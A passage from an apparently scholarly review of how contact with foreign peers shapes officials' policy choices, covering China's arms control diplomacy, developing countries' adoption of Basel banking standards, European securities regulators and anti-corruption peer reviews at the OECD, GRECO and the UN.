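- Many of the developing countries that China wanted to support were sponsoring the indefinite extension.
- A 25-year limit would let other countries prepare to build nuclear weapons as soon as it expired.
- More than 90 of the 178 members had already sponsored the indefinite extension, which was enough to pass it.

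Beijing changed its position. If Sha's memory is accurate, a delegate who felt an obligation to foreign colleagues helped change his government's policy. But he was recalling events from 21 years earlier, in a story that flatters him. He also believed that indefinite extension was right, and none of his arguments to Beijing mentioned his own embarrassment. His third argument also shows that China gave up little by changing its position, because it could no longer affect the result.

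Friendship had less effect when more was at stake. Dhanapala, who presided over the conference, told Sha that China should set an example by giving up its nuclear weapons first. Sha answered that the United States and Russia had to go first.

### Two landmine treaties

In the landmine case, governments revised a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 1996 to set new manufacturing standards that would make anti-personnel mines less dangerous to civilians. The costs fell on the Chinese army, which made good money selling mines and wanted to continue. According to Ambrosetti's account of Johnston's evidence, Chinese diplomats again looked for a compromise that would spare China condemnation, and China accepted the revised protocol.

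China refused, however, to sign the Ottawa Convention of 1997, which bans anti-personnel mines altogether, and it resisted criticism of its human rights record. Johnston discusses both as cases in which social pressure failed. Ambrosetti finds this the most enlightening part of the chapter because it shows when collective pressure is weak. Campaigning organisations had promoted the Ottawa ban loudly outside the usual diplomatic forums, and many major powers did not join. A Chinese delegate who opposed the ban therefore had respected countries on his side, whereas blocking the revised protocol would have annoyed the people he regularly negotiated with.

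The comparison fits Asch's finding that pressure to conform falls sharply when one other person dissents. But it does not isolate the effect of the audience, since a total ban would also have burdened the army more than new manufacturing standards. The army's General Staff also led coordination with the Foreign Ministry on landmine policy in the late 1990s, so the diplomats may have had less influence by then.

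### Was anyone persuaded?

Johnston's evidence for persuasion comes from the ASEAN Regional Forum, where Southeast Asian governments discuss security with China, the United States and others. He argued that Chinese officials came to believe countries in the region could improve their security by cooperating. Ambrosetti thinks this is the weakest part of the book. It relies partly on official speeches and press coverage, which are poor evidence of belief. Chinese leaders also had a strategic reason to like a regional forum, because it might help them resist American pressure.

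One episode from the Forum looks more like a response to approval. In August 1995 its members encouraged one another to publish statements of defence policy, and three months later China published a paper on arms control. The paper contained little new information, but foreign governments welcomed it more warmly than many Chinese officials had expected. Gill and Medeiros report that many Chinese diplomats then called for a fuller paper. The army led the drafting of this second paper, which China published in July 1998, in time for the Forum's next meeting, though it also revealed little.

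The scientific exchanges may have changed more minds. Medeiros reports that the American physicist Richard Garwin's arguments about the spread of nuclear weapons apparently helped persuade one Chinese weapons institute to support joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. American critics of missile defence also influenced younger Chinese scientists, who then pressed the Foreign Ministry to take the subject more seriously. Persuasion was easy here because American missile defences threatened China's small nuclear force. The Americans had less success on peaceful nuclear explosions. They explained that the Soviet programme had failed economically, but China still asked for an exception for them in the test-ban talks. Medeiros cautions that most of the evidence for this kind of influence is anecdotes and coincidences in timing.

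### Other explanations

Relations with the United States explain some of China's decisions better than peer influence does. In 1997 China promised not to start any new nuclear cooperation with Iran. In return, the United States agreed to activate a nuclear trade agreement between the two countries that had been dormant since 1985. Chinese officials told Gill and Medeiros that China's leaders had cancelled two projects in Iran mainly to improve relations with the United States.

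American pressure on the test ban was less direct, and many other governments also criticised China. But Ambrosetti objects that Johnston pays too little attention to the power that may lie behind collective disapproval. Sha's story supports this objection. The American envoy Thomas Graham had visited about a hundred capitals to build support for the indefinite extension, so American lobbying partly produced the majority of developing countries that impressed Beijing.

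The test ban may also have been a smaller military sacrifice for China than it appeared. In 1999 the Chinese government stated that it had mastered the design of smaller warheads in the 1970s and 1980s. If so, its leaders could already trust their weapons when they signed the treaty. The six hurried tests of 1994–96 suggest that China's scientists still had something to learn, but they had finished testing by July 1996. Foreign disapproval did not stop those tests, and China made its main concessions only when the series was nearly finished. This timing suggests that concern for standing had more effect once China had less to gain militarily from further tests.

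A third possibility is that China's leaders had already made the main decision. Chinese officials said from the start of the talks that they wanted a treaty by the end of 1996. Gill and Medeiros think this suggests that the leadership had agreed in principle by 1993 or earlier. If so, two years of meetings in Geneva could explain why China gave up its exceptions, since the leaders may at first have expected to keep testing under one of them, but not why it signed.

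Johnston answers some of these doubts by studying a government that should have been especially resistant to social pressure and by reporting where the pressure failed. But Olson notes that it is hard to show both that social contact changed the officials and that the officials then changed policy. All the interviews were anonymous, so they are difficult to check, and Johnston acknowledged that the secrecy of Chinese security policy was an obstacle.

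Ambrosetti mainly objects that Johnston separates reputation too sharply from material power. An official who is respected abroad may gain staff, budget and influence at home. The Foreign Ministry's arms controllers gained their own department the year after China signed the test ban, so they had reason to want treaties whether or not they cared what Dhanapala thought of them.

The army officers who served in Geneva are a useful comparison because they met many of the same foreigners but worked for a different employer. One of them, Zou Yunhua, wrote in 1994 that a test ban was inevitable, but the military as a whole still argued for more tests. This suggests that an official's home agency mattered more than contact abroad, although a few officers on rotation were unlikely to change the position of such a large institution.

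The case therefore provides good evidence that specialists who dealt with foreigners brought foreign disapproval into China's internal debates and sometimes won those debates. There is much less evidence that they did so because they wanted their foreign counterparts' respect.

### What became of the specialists

By 2001 China's arms control community had university courses, its own journals and an umbrella association under the Foreign Ministry. But it had lost one of its main official links abroad in 1999, when the United States suspended exchanges between the two countries' nuclear weapons laboratories after a congressional report accused China of stealing warhead designs.

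China increasingly used its specialists' skills to oppose American policy. From 1999 Sha argued against US missile defence in interviews with American newspapers and at international conferences. Chinese delegates blocked progress at the Conference on Disarmament to press the United States to negotiate a ban on weapons in space. Medeiros considers this campaign more sophisticated than China's earlier diplomacy, but the United States still announced in December 2001 that it would leave the treaty limiting missile defences.

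Sha said in 2016 that the five nuclear powers had gone on to use the arrangement from their daily meetings for terrorism and other security questions, and that they regularly repeated their promise not to test. Neither China nor the United States had ratified the test ban by then, twenty years after signing it.

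## Banking supervision: do connected regulators adopt the same rules?

The Chinese case concerns one government, so it cannot show how often officials' contacts abroad change national rules. Banking supervision allows a comparison across many countries. Most governments have no seat on the Basel Committee and can decide how much of its standards to adopt. Their supervisors meet foreign colleagues in regional and specialist networks, so researchers can check whether a country adopts more of the standards when its supervisors meet colleagues from countries that have adopted many of them.

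### What the standards require

Basel I, agreed in 1988, required banks to hold capital worth at least 8 percent of their assets, after weighting the assets by risk. A loan of 100 to a company counted in full, so the bank needed 8 of capital against it. A home mortgage of 100 counted half and needed 4, and a loan to a rich country's government needed none. Jones (2020), in *Regulatory interdependence in global finance*, quotes Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England, who said a competent clerk could do the sums on the back of a small envelope.

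Basel II (2004) was far more complicated. It covered trading losses and losses from failures inside the bank, such as fraud, as well as unpaid loans. For each kind of risk, regulators could give banks a standard formula or let them use their own statistical models. Basel II also set out how supervisors should examine banks and what banks should tell the public. Haldane estimated that a large bank could easily need more than 200 million calculations to find its required capital.

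The Committee agreed on Basel III in stages between 2010 and 2017. The new rules kept the basic 8 percent minimum but required at least 4.5 of those 8 percentage points to come from ordinary shares and retained profits, with buffers on top. They also limited banks' total borrowing, whatever the risk of their assets. One liquidity ratio required banks to hold enough easily sold assets to survive a month of heavy withdrawals. A second required them to fund long-term lending with money that depositors and investors were unlikely to withdraw within a year.

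### Why outsiders adopt them

Countries outside the Basel Committee don't have to follow its standards, but many do, though most choose the simpler parts. In a 2015 survey of 100 such jurisdictions, 90 had implemented at least part of Basel II or were doing so, and 81 had taken steps towards Basel III, according to VoxEU's *Basel standards and developing countries* (2018).

The standards often suit these countries badly. The Committee wrote Basel II and III for large international banks, but many poor countries have small banks that lend mainly at home, and their supervisory agencies have few staff. The problem is mostly the standards' complexity, since many developing countries already required more capital than Basel did. In 2011 the World Bank, the IMF and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among large economies, advised countries whose banks are less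 connected internationally to get the basics of supervision right first. Even many Committee members apply the full standards only to their largest banks.

Jones and Zeitz (2019), in *Financial convergence in the financial periphery*, describe four kinds of connection that could lead a regulator to adopt the standards anyway:

- Foreign banks enter the country. Two supervisors who share responsibility for a bank can work together more easily if they use the same rules. Vietnamese regulators wanted a "common language" with the home supervisors of incoming banks.
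- The country's own banks expand abroad. The US Federal Reserve, for example, can license a foreign bank only if its home authorities supervise the whole group properly, and it long used the Basel standards as a guide.
- Supervisors meet in professional networks, where they may learn from colleagues or copy those they regard as leaders.
- The country competes for international capital. Investors and rating agencies often treat Basel rules as a sign of sound regulation, so a government may not want to fall behind its rivals.

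The first, second and fourth are mainly material inducements. The third could involve persuasion or acculturation. Jones and Zeitz expect supervisors to face disapproval from colleagues if they fail to carry out a programme the network has agreed on. They also mention that if a bank collapses, a supervisor who followed international best practice is harder to blame than one who designed her own rules. She might therefore copy her peers to avoid blame, without caring what they think of her.

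### Measuring the influence of connected countries

Jones and Zeitz divided Basel II into ten components, such as the standard formula for credit risk, and counted how many each country had adopted. They used the supervisors' own survey answers for about 80 countries. Their main analysis covers the 96 countries in their data that were outside the Basel Committee in 2008.

The study measured professional ties between countries by their membership in 12 networks of banking supervisors. Some networks were regional, such as the Caribbean group, while others brought together French-speaking supervisors, Islamic finance regulators or offshore financial centres. Two countries had a tie if they shared at least one network. Thailand, for instance, had ties to 18 other countries.

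They then used a spatial lag model, which estimates whether a country's choice follows the choices of the countries it is tied to. With a single kind of tie, the model is

y = c + ρ × m + (effects of other variables) + error

Here y is the number of components the country has adopted, c is a constant, and m is the average number that its connected countries had adopted a year earlier. The model estimates ρ, the difference in y associated with a difference of one in m. As an invented example, suppose a country shares networks with four others that have adopted 2, 3, 5 and 6 components, so m is 4. If each of the four had adopted one more, m would be 5, and with ρ = 0.5 the model's prediction for y would be half a component higher.

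Because m is an average, it does not depend on the number of ties. A country tied to five others that have each adopted two components gets an m of 2, while a country tied to a single full adopter gets 10.

The full model included a separate average for each of the four kinds of connection and a fifth for trading partners. The fifth was a check. If countries resembled their trading partners just as much, the pattern would probably reflect general economic ties. Jones and Zeitz also accounted for region, recent IMF agreements, the size and concentration of the banking sector, corruption, democracy, foreign investment and the central bank's independence.

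ρ was 1.085 for professional networks and 0.572 for the foreign countries where a country's own banks operated, and both were statistically significant. The averages for incoming foreign banks, competitors for capital and trading partners were not significant in the full model.

Comparing the raw figures would exaggerate the difference between networks and banks, because the network averages varied less from country to country. The table therefore uses one standard deviation, a typical difference between countries. The first two results are ρ multiplied by that difference.

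| What differs between two countries | Typical difference | Expected difference in components adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Average adoption in shared networks | 0.86 components | 0.93 |
| Average adoption where own banks operate | 1.28 components | 0.73 |
| Private credit as a share of GDP | 42 percentage points | 0.63 |
| Score on a corruption index | 18 points | 0.90 |
| Concentration of the banking sector | 20 points | 0.96 |

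On this measure, peers mattered slightly more than banks abroad and about as much as conditions at home. An effect of roughly one component is substantial, because countries outside the Committee had adopted an average of only three or four of the ten by 2015.

### How far to trust the result

When Jones and Zeitz repeated their main model for 2013, the network result disappeared and only competition for capital was significant. Countries whose competitors had adopted three more components tended to have adopted 0.83 more themselves. A typical difference in competitors' adoption corresponded to about 0.88 more.

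This second test was weaker. Large emerging economies had joined the Committee in 2009, and Jones and Zeitz also excluded EU members, so only 65 countries remained. The ties also overlapped, and most of the averages were significant when the model included only one at a time, which suggests that it had trouble separating their effects. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the 2008 figure holds generally.

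In further checks with a different statistical method, professional networks were significant in both years, while banks abroad were not significant in either. These results support peer influence less strongly than they appear to, because some of the checks included the Committee's own members, who had promised to adopt the standards. In those checks, the average for trading partners also became significant, so the results probably reflected the members' shared commitment.

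The timing is a more basic problem. The model compares a country's total in 2008 with its peers' total in 2007. A country that adopted six components in 2005, before any of its peers, would still seem to be following them if they had caught up by 2007. Jones and Zeitz did not study the order of adoption because their theory makes no predictions about timing.

The estimate is also suspiciously large. A ρ above one means that countries more than match their peers' changes, which is odd if they are only imitating them. The true figure may be lower, since the estimate has a margin of error. But one would also expect a figure this high if members of a network shared something else that the model missed.

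Selection effects could produce this pattern. Offshore financial centres form a network because they do the same kind of business, and they all need to convince foreigners that their banks are safe. They might adopt similar rules even if their supervisors never met. The adjustment for region removes some of these similarities, but few of those in networks that countries join for reasons other than geography.

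Shared membership is also a crude measure of a professional relationship. Two supervisors who have worked closely for ten years count the same as two who have never spoken. Counting the networks that two countries share gave similar results, but that also doesn't measure whose opinion a supervisor values.

### Who made the decisions

Case studies can at least show who wanted the standards and why. For *The Political Economy of Bank Regulation in Developing Countries* (Jones, 2020), fourteen researchers studied ten countries and one monetary union, and interviewed more than 200 regulators, bankers and other practitioners. The table shows how many of the 18 Basel II and III components each had adopted by January 2019.

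| Main driver, according to the project | Components adopted |
|---|---|
| Politicians seeking growth through finance | Pakistan 14, Rwanda 10, Ghana 8 |
| International financial institutions | West African Economic and Monetary Union 10 |
| Regulators | Tanzania 8, Kenya 7, Bolivia 5 |
| Regulators, with little enforcement | Nigeria 6 |
| Politicians, with little enforcement | Angola 5, Vietnam 3 |
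| Politicians who wanted to control lending | Ethiopia 0 |

The three countries where politicians pushed successfully for adoption adopted an average of 10.7 components, compared with 6.7 where regulators did. Eleven cases are too few to prove much, but the comparison makes it doubtful that well-connected regulators drive adoption most strongly. Regulators may know better than politicians which rules their banks cannot manage, or they may have less power to impose the rules they want.

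Bolivia's regulators had strong foreign connections but also faced powerful politicians. The regulators wrote many Basel rules into a draft law, and the politicians added caps on interest rates and targets for lending to certain industries. Ethiopia's supervisors had heard a lot about the standards from donors and the IMF but saw little use for Basel II and III, and their government wanted to direct credit itself.

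### Central bankers in West Africa

Peer influence on supervisors seems most likely in the West African Economic and Monetary Union. Its eight members, including Senegal and Côte d'Ivoire, share a currency and a central bank, the BCEAO. The union's banks lend mostly at home and do not raise money on international markets. In 2015 about 14 percent of their loans were troubled. Yet in June 2016 the union adopted large parts of Basel II and Basel III at the same time.

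The legal scholar Ousseni Illy and the economist Seydou Ouedraogo investigated why in a chapter of Jones's volume. They interviewed 38 people in five of the countries, including central bankers, commercial bankers and ministers.

The central bank had introduced foreign standards before. By 1988 a third of the region's banks were in difficulty, and the crisis eventually cost Côte d'Ivoire about a quarter of its annual output. The BCEAO's governor at the time, Alassane Ouattara, had previously run the IMF's Africa department. He championed a common Banking Commission to replace the national supervisors, as well as Basel I, whose first requirements the union adopted in 1991. He was both an internationally connected central banker and a former IMF official, so it is hard to say which background mattered more.

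The bank considered Basel II from 2004 but did not adopt it. It started again in 2013, with technical help from the IMF in studying how the new rules would affect banks and in drafting them. The rules took effect in January 2018, with some parts delayed until 2022. They raised the minimum capital ratio from 8 to 9 percent, above Basel III's basic requirement, and included both liquidity ratios, which most low-income countries had avoided.

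Hardly anyone in the member countries had asked for this. The national development plans of seven of them do not mention banking regulation. A minister told the researchers that governments seemed to leave everything to the BCEAO because they lacked the technical knowledge. Finance ministers formally approved the rules, but several of them were on loan from the BCEAO and would return to it. BCEAO officials therefore had unusually wide discretion in practice.

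Commercial bankers were unenthusiastic. One said of the BCEAO's meeting with banks that "it was not a consultation". Bankers from large foreign groups mostly objected to the timetable, because their parent companies already used the standards. Independent local banks strongly opposed the reform, and one executive thought his bank could never have existed under such rules. The banks won a year's delay.

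BCEAO officials met many foreign peers in groups of French-speaking, African, and West and Central African supervisors. The BCEAO was also the only representative of low-income countries on the Basel Consultative Group, through which the Basel Committee talks to outsiders. Its relationship with Morocco was especially close because Moroccan banks held 29 percent of the union's bank assets. The two central banks' governors visited each other, and the Moroccan central bank helped with the new rules.

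Officials at the BCEAO described the groups mainly as places to get information and learn from colleagues' experience. They said the relationship with Morocco had made adoption easier. That could reflect admiration for Moroccan supervisors who already used the newer rules, but the two sides also supervised many of the same banks, which was a practical reason to use the same rules.

The interviewees attributed more influence to the IMF than to any peer group, and some at the central bank said outright that the IMF was "pushing". In January 2015, before the studies of the rules' effects were complete, the IMF's head, Christine Lagarde, praised the move to Basel II and III in a speech at the BCEAO. The IMF had not encouraged adoption everywhere. Belize, for example, reported that it was not implementing Basel II because the IMF had directly advised against it.

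The timing also supports the IMF explanation. The BCEAO had belonged to the West and Central African group since 1994 and the French-speaking group since 2004, but the reform moved forward only after the IMF's help began. Moroccan banks had also been expanding in the region during those years, so the IMF's help was not the only change.

Illy and Ouedraogo seem unsure how to classify the case. They call it regulator-driven in their introduction, but attribute it to pressure from international financial institutions in their conclusion and in *WAEMU*, a shorter summary. Local bankers suspected France, whose banks complained that African competitors faced lighter rules. France has seats on the boards of the BCEAO and the Banking Commission and was the second-largest donor to the IMF's regional assistance centre in 2014, but the researchers found no evidence of a joint campaign.

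Even the IMF's pressure may have worked partly because officials cared about their professional standing. Each member country had borrowed from the IMF under successive programmes, but the loan conditions did not mention banking regulation. A senior national official said the central bank repeated the IMF's position "in order to be well graded by it". Good grades could help the region's governments get loans, but they could also matter to officials whose training centre relied on French academics and on trainers who had taken IMF courses. These central bankers perhaps valued the judgement of IMF economists more than that of any other colleagues.

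The BCEAO's leaders gave more conventional reasons. In an interview with Oxford Business Group (*Tiémoko Meyliet Koné, Governor, the Central Bank of West African States*), Governor Tiémoko Koné said the reform would keep the banking system solid as international groups expanded and banks offered more varied products. This argument is reasonable, and he may have believed it, but it does not explain why the region needed rules that the IMF considered premature for some other developing countries.

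### Politicians in Ghana

Ghana borders three members of the union, and its supervisors belong to some of the same networks, but its progress on Basel standards depended on which party governed. The New Patriotic Party wanted to make the country a financial centre for West Africa and had close ties to international finance. Its rival, the National Democratic Congress, preferred to direct credit to productive industries and support local banks. Jones reports that steps to implement Basel and similar standards coincided with the New Patriotic Party's periods in office. After the party returned to power in 2017, Ghana quickly adopted major parts of Basel II and III.

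This is useful evidence because the supervisors' peers changed much less than the government did. If foreign colleagues had been the main influence, progress should have continued under both parties. But a small group of central bank officials with strong connections to international financial institutions worked closely with the New Patriotic Party's politicians. Peers may have influenced what these officials wanted, but when they could get it depended on elections.

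### Rules that exist mainly on paper

All these counts measure published rules, which supervisors may not enforce. Angola's banks lent to political insiders, often without collateral. After a payments crisis in 2009 and the fall in oil prices from 2014, the country issued many new rules to reassure foreign financial institutions, but the government delayed them or left them unenforced. Nigeria's regulators sincerely favoured Basel II but enforced it slowly, because strict enforcement would have exposed several weak banks.

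In West Africa, a shortage of staff was part of the problem. The Banking Commission's secretariat was responsible for more than a hundred banks in 2015 but had only 120 employees, fewer than half of whom worked on supervision. In 2017 the IMF found that the region's monetary union was not effectively enforcing even its older, looser rules. Later assessments were more favourable. The IMF's *West African Economic and Monetary Union* (2022) concluded that the rules now matched international standards, and the IMF also reported that supervision had become more proactive and focused on risk. The IMF had helped write those rules, so it was partly judging its own work.

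A country that adopts rules without enforcing them may be trying to satisfy foreign supervisors or investors, and neither group sees much of its supervisors' daily decisions. Unenforced rules therefore do not show which audience the country had in mind, although they resemble the outward conformity that Goodman and Jinks treat as a sign of acculturation. They are mainly evidence against persuasion, and only where supervisors could have enforced the rules and chose not to.

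Adopting ill-suited rules also does harm. West African banks had to change their computer systems and accounting at the same time, often with the same few specialists, and the expense fell most heavily on small independent banks. Regulators can avoid some of this harm by adapting the standards. The Philippines, for example, changed the risk weights on loans to small and medium-sized businesses so that the rules would not discourage such lending. Jones finds that partial adoption seems to reassure outsiders about as well as full adoption. A country that adopts everything therefore probably has a reason other than reassuring outsiders, such as its supervisors' own idea of good practice or the influence of an adviser who drafted the rules.

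### Central and peripheral regulators in Europe

The Committee of European Securities Regulators, founded in 2001, brought together the authorities that oversee stock markets and investment funds. *The policy-making structure of European regulatory networks and the domestic adoption* (Maggetti and Gilardi, 2011) examines whether the regulators most involved in the committee's work adopted its voluntary standards faster.

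Maggetti and Gilardi scored each pair of regulators by the years they had served together on the network's board and in its permanent and working groups. If two regulators shared one group for three years and another for one year, those groups added four to their score. A regulator with many strong ties counted as central. Maggetti and Gilardi then looked at a 2003 standard on how countries should check that companies follow international accounting rules. The network's own review panel had marked each item in the standard as implemented, partly implemented or not implemented in each country.

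Across 29 countries, more central regulators had adopted more of the standard by 2006. The coefficient was 0.41 with a standard error of 0.18, so the true relationship could be very weak or nearly twice as strong as estimated. A model with only the number of bodies involved in enforcement explained 12 percent of the variation, and adding centrality raised this to 24 percent.

Most of the others then caught up. According to the published estimates, a country that had adopted nothing by 2006 would have adopted about 70 percent of the standard by 2010, and one that had adopted half would have reached about 88 percent. Some catching up was inevitable, because countries that had already adopted everything could not adopt more. But the result suggests that centrality affected how quickly countries adopted the standard more than how much of it they eventually adopted.

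Central regulators also came mostly from older EU members and, among the newer members, from countries with large financial industries. Length of EU membership, the size of the industry and the interaction between them explained 84 percent of the variation in centrality. The model of adoption did not account for length of membership or industry size, so older members may have adopted faster simply because they had more experience with European rules.

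Another possible explanation is authorship, since a working group of the national regulators wrote the standard that they were responsible for adopting at home. The regulators most involved in writing it would have understood it best and had the most say in its content. Maggetti and Gilardi favour an explanation based on information, because central regulators seemed to adopt the standard sooner but not necessarily to adopt more of it. They also point out that a central regulator may have enough influence to resist peer pressure, in which case centrality would be a poor measure of exposure to it.

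Maggetti and Gilardi say their findings support a 2010 study of insider trading rules by David Bach and Abraham Newman. They cite it for the view that regulators' networks bring national policies closer together and that leading regulators shape other countries' agendas. But a small country's regulator may follow a leading one for market access rather than out of respect. Maggetti and Gilardi chose the securities network partly because its members were especially likely to adopt common rules, so they expect weaker effects in other European networks.

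### Respect, learning, pressure and advertising

None of these studies measured whether supervisors wanted their colleagues' respect. The closest to direct evidence is a summary by Oxford's Global Economic Governance Programme, which ran the eleven-case project. It lists a wish to "bolster their professional standing" among the reasons politicians, regulators and large banks implement international standards. But it also lists attracting investment, and does not report how often regulators in particular cited professional standing.

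Learning explains part of the pattern. Countries with larger and more concentrated banking sectors adopted more of Basel II, and most countries preferred its simpler parts, as we would expect if supervisors considered what suited them. Learning does not explain the West African liquidity ratios well, because they had few advocates in the region and were not based on evidence that similar countries had benefited from them.

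The statistics probably understate the IMF's influence. Jones and Zeitz controlled for whether a country had a recent IMF agreement, but in West Africa the IMF exerted its influence through advice, training and drafting, and its loan conditions didn't cover bank capital. The variable also wouldn't capture the opposite advice that Belize received. The Oxford project concluded that the IMF and World Bank generally exert less direct pressure than earlier researchers had assumed, with important exceptions.

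The effect of signaling to investors is also hard to isolate. Jones and Zeitz treated countries with the same credit rating as competitors for capital, but such countries often have similar economies and might choose similar rules even if no investor was watching. The Ghanaian and Angolan cases are better evidence that governments were considering outsiders' money, though they do not show how much investors cared.

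These studies lack the data needed to test the effect of standing, such as which foreign colleagues supervisors most respect and when each country joined a network. The Basel Committee's expansion in 2009 gave several supervisors new peers at a known date, but their governments also committed to adopting the standards and letting other members check their progress. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore mix the effect of new colleagues with that of formal review.

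## Formal peer reviews: what happens in the room

In most networks, officials learn about one another's conduct only in passing. A formal peer review devotes part of a meeting to one country's record, which the responsible officials have to defend in front of foreign colleagues who do similar work. Governments review one another on corruption, money laundering, trade policy and human rights, usually without any power to punish. If officials change their conduct because they care what their peers think of them, the effect should be easiest to see in these reviews.

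### A bribery review at the OECD

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich market economies, has a Working Group on Bribery that monitors a 1997 convention against bribing foreign officials to win business. Every government has a reason to be lax in enforcing it, because its exporters may win more contracts if they can bribe while their competitors cannot. The group began its reviews in 1999 and first checked whether members had passed the necessary laws. Later rounds look at how the laws work and whether prosecutors use them.

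Jongen (2018), in *The authority of peer reviews among states in the global governance of corruption*, describes the procedure. Suppose a prosecutor represents a country that has received several credible reports of bribery by its exporters but has investigated none of them. Her review would go roughly like this:

1. Her government fills in a long questionnaire. She needs answers from several ministries, some of which have hardly heard of the convention.
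2. Experts from two other member countries visit for about a week, with support from OECD staff. They question officials and informally consult companies and campaign groups.
3. The visitors draft a report with recommendations, which goes to the whole group.
4. The group debates the draft behind closed doors in Paris. Any delegate can ask her why she has opened no cases. The group can change the text, and it adopts the report by "consensus minus one", which means that every country except hers has to agree.
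5. The OECD publishes the report.
6. She has to come back and report on progress. If there is too little, the group can make her country repeat the evaluation, contact her minister, send a delegation or issue a critical press statement.

The group meets four times a year, so she will soon see the same people again. Delegates who ignore its expectations, for example by not answering requests for evidence, risk mild ostracism. But a critical report can also help her. If she has been asking for more investigators, she can show the report to her minister, much as the Swedish delegate Danielsson used the Basel Committee.

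Delegates seem to feel this pressure personally. In a 2015 survey, 55 of the 61 delegates who answered the question said they felt pressure from the group to carry out its recommendations. Some told interviewers they were nervous before their country's review, and described meetings as tense and sometimes aggressive.

It is less clear that delegates mainly feared their colleagues' low opinion. When they talked about peer pressure, they most often mentioned the threat of a repeat evaluation, which takes months of work across several departments. Some also worried that other countries would stop helping them with investigations. These are practical consequences, even though colleagues impose them. Other remarks are more consistent with concern for standing. One delegate said his country did not want to look less effective than a particular other member, and he felt this way without anyone having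 to criticise him.

Pressure from the public was weaker. Among participants in the group's work, 54 of 71 thought it put a lot of pressure on governments through their peers, while 36 of 70 thought it did so through the public. Few voters care about bribes that their country's companies pay abroad, and one delegate complained that a negative report had drawn little attention at home. More voters care after a scandal. Germany prosecuted more cases after the one at the electronics company Siemens, and ministers can then use the group's old recommendations as a ready list of reforms.

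### What makes colleagues' criticism count

Jongen compared the OECD group with two other anti-corruption reviews. The Council of Europe's Group of States against Corruption, or GRECO, then had 49 members and works in much the same way. The United Nations mechanism covered 183 countries and gives the reviewed government far more control. Jongen surveyed 558 delegates, diplomats and staff between July and December 2015, of whom 272 replied, and drew on 45 interviews. The table shows average answers on a scale from 1 to 4, where higher is better.

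| How well the review does | OECD | GRECO | UN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exerting peer pressure | 2.92 | 2.69 | 2.30 |
| Exerting public pressure | 2.61 | 2.61 | 2.10 |
| Giving an accurate picture of a country | 2.96 | 3.07 | 2.68 |
| Avoiding political bias | 2.44 | 2.97 | 2.60 |
| Trust among delegates | 2.84 | 2.92 | 2.93 |

Differences between reviews accounted for about 12 percent of the variation in participants' answers on peer pressure. That is a fair amount for an opinion survey, but participants in the same review still disagreed a good deal.

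All three groups meet in private, so privacy cannot explain the difference. It may still be necessary. The OECD group closes its meetings so that delegates will speak frankly, and a prosecutor is unlikely to discuss an unfinished investigation in front of journalists. But the UN group never discusses individual countries' reports, so its members have little need for frankness. One delegate said the meetings were "just countries reading out statements". A government under UN review can also veto criticism in its own report and refuse a visit, and at the time nobody checked afterwards whether it had followed the recommendations.

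Publishing the full report seems to matter less than one might expect. The OECD publishes every report, while GRECO needs the country's consent to publish, yet participants gave both the same score for public pressure. Campaigners still want more openness. UNCAC Coalition (2026) looked at four anti-corruption reviews, including GRECO's and the OECD's, and found continuing weaknesses in access to information and in how far civil society can take part.

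Expertise seems to help, mostly because experts know which questions to ask. The people at OECD and GRECO meetings are mostly prosecutors and specialist civil servants. The UN meetings include many career diplomats posted to Vienna, who often don't know enough about corruption law to challenge another country's account. These diplomats are also less likely to report what they learn to the people who write the laws. Experts still carry out the UN's country reviews, however, and the officials Jongen interviewed described those reviews as technical and fair.

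A wider comparison by the Maastricht University project that included her research gives less support to this explanation. It covered five reviews, on human rights, trade and economic policy as well as corruption. It found that the review's procedures, and whether participants accepted pressure as a proper part of it, best explained how much pressure they felt. Participants' expertise, the policy area and the organisation running the review did not explain it. Experts may therefore sharpen the questions in a group that already accepts tough questioning, but they may not be necessary for pressure in general. Participants in the UN's human rights review, for example, thought it particularly good at putting pressure on governments.

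The finding about acceptance fits the theory of acculturation. In the UN anti-corruption mechanism, several Western European delegates wanted peer pressure, while several from other regions thought reviews should help countries learn without intruding on them. A delegate who thinks her colleagues have no right to criticise her will probably resent their criticism more than she fears it.

Participants thought the OECD group exerted the most pressure but was also the most politically biased. Many attributed both to the United States, which sent large, well-prepared delegations, had a seat on the group's management committee and enforced its own law against foreign bribery more actively than any other country. Other delegates thought this influence was unfair in a review among equals, but some also credited it with getting the slowest countries to act. Part of the pressure therefore came from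 a powerful country, which delegates may fear for reasons unrelated to professional respect.

Trust does not explain the differences either. Jongen had expected delegates in the smaller groups to trust one another more, but trust scores were almost the same in small and large groups. Size seems to have mattered because it is hard to get many different governments to agree to a demanding procedure.

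These results are participants' perceptions, which depended partly on what they were used to. Delegates who also attended the OECD group or GRECO tended to find the UN mechanism disappointing. African participants gave it an average of 3.20 for helping countries learn from one another, while Western Europeans gave it 2.50. Three reviews are also too few to separate the effects of expert delegates, debates on each country and regular follow-up, because GRECO and the OECD group have all three and the UN mechanism had none of them in its meetings.

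### Going easy on one another

Reviewers know that they will be reviewed too. A delegate who criticises a neighbour this year may need the neighbour's goodwill next year, so both may prefer to say little. This is the main way a peer review can fail, because an official has nothing to fear from colleagues who have quietly agreed not to embarrass one another.

The World Trade Organization's reviews of its members' trade policies are an extreme case. *The WTO's Trade Policy Review Mechanism* (2014), published by the think tank ECIPE, calls the reports "relentlessly uncritical" and says observers see no discernible effect on trade policy.

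Leniency also occurs in the stricter reviews. Participants told Jongen that friendly governments in the OECD group defended one another against recommendations that would be hard to carry out. Neighbours and countries with similar legal systems sometimes went easy on each other, and several delegates admitted doing so themselves. Similar leniency occurred in GRECO.

Precedent also gives delegates a reason to keep recommendations out of each other's reports. Once the group has told one country to change a law, it will expect the same of other countries with that law. A delegate whose own country has the same weakness in its law therefore has an interest in blocking the recommendation, even if she does not care about the colleague under review.

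The same concern can make delegates stricter after their own review. Those who have received an unwelcome recommendation often insist that nobody else should escape it. If this is common, a group should become harsher as a round goes on and more of its members have been reviewed, which would give countries that go first an advantage. Nobody seems to have tested this, though it would be fairly easy to compare early and late reports on countries with similar laws.

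Participants in the UN mechanism reported hardly any trading of favours over country reports. But the UN group does not adopt these reports, so delegates have nothing to trade. The reviewed government can also negotiate the text of its report directly with the reviewers, so it has less need of support from other delegations.

Several parts of the OECD procedure make leniency harder. A friendly examiner has to agree on a draft with a second examiner from another country, and OECD staff add information and compare the draft with earlier reports. The examiners also hear from people outside government, who have no reason to protect the government. In the debate, one sympathetic delegate faces more than forty others. But consensus minus one removes only the reviewed country's veto, so a close ally can still hold out for softer wording.

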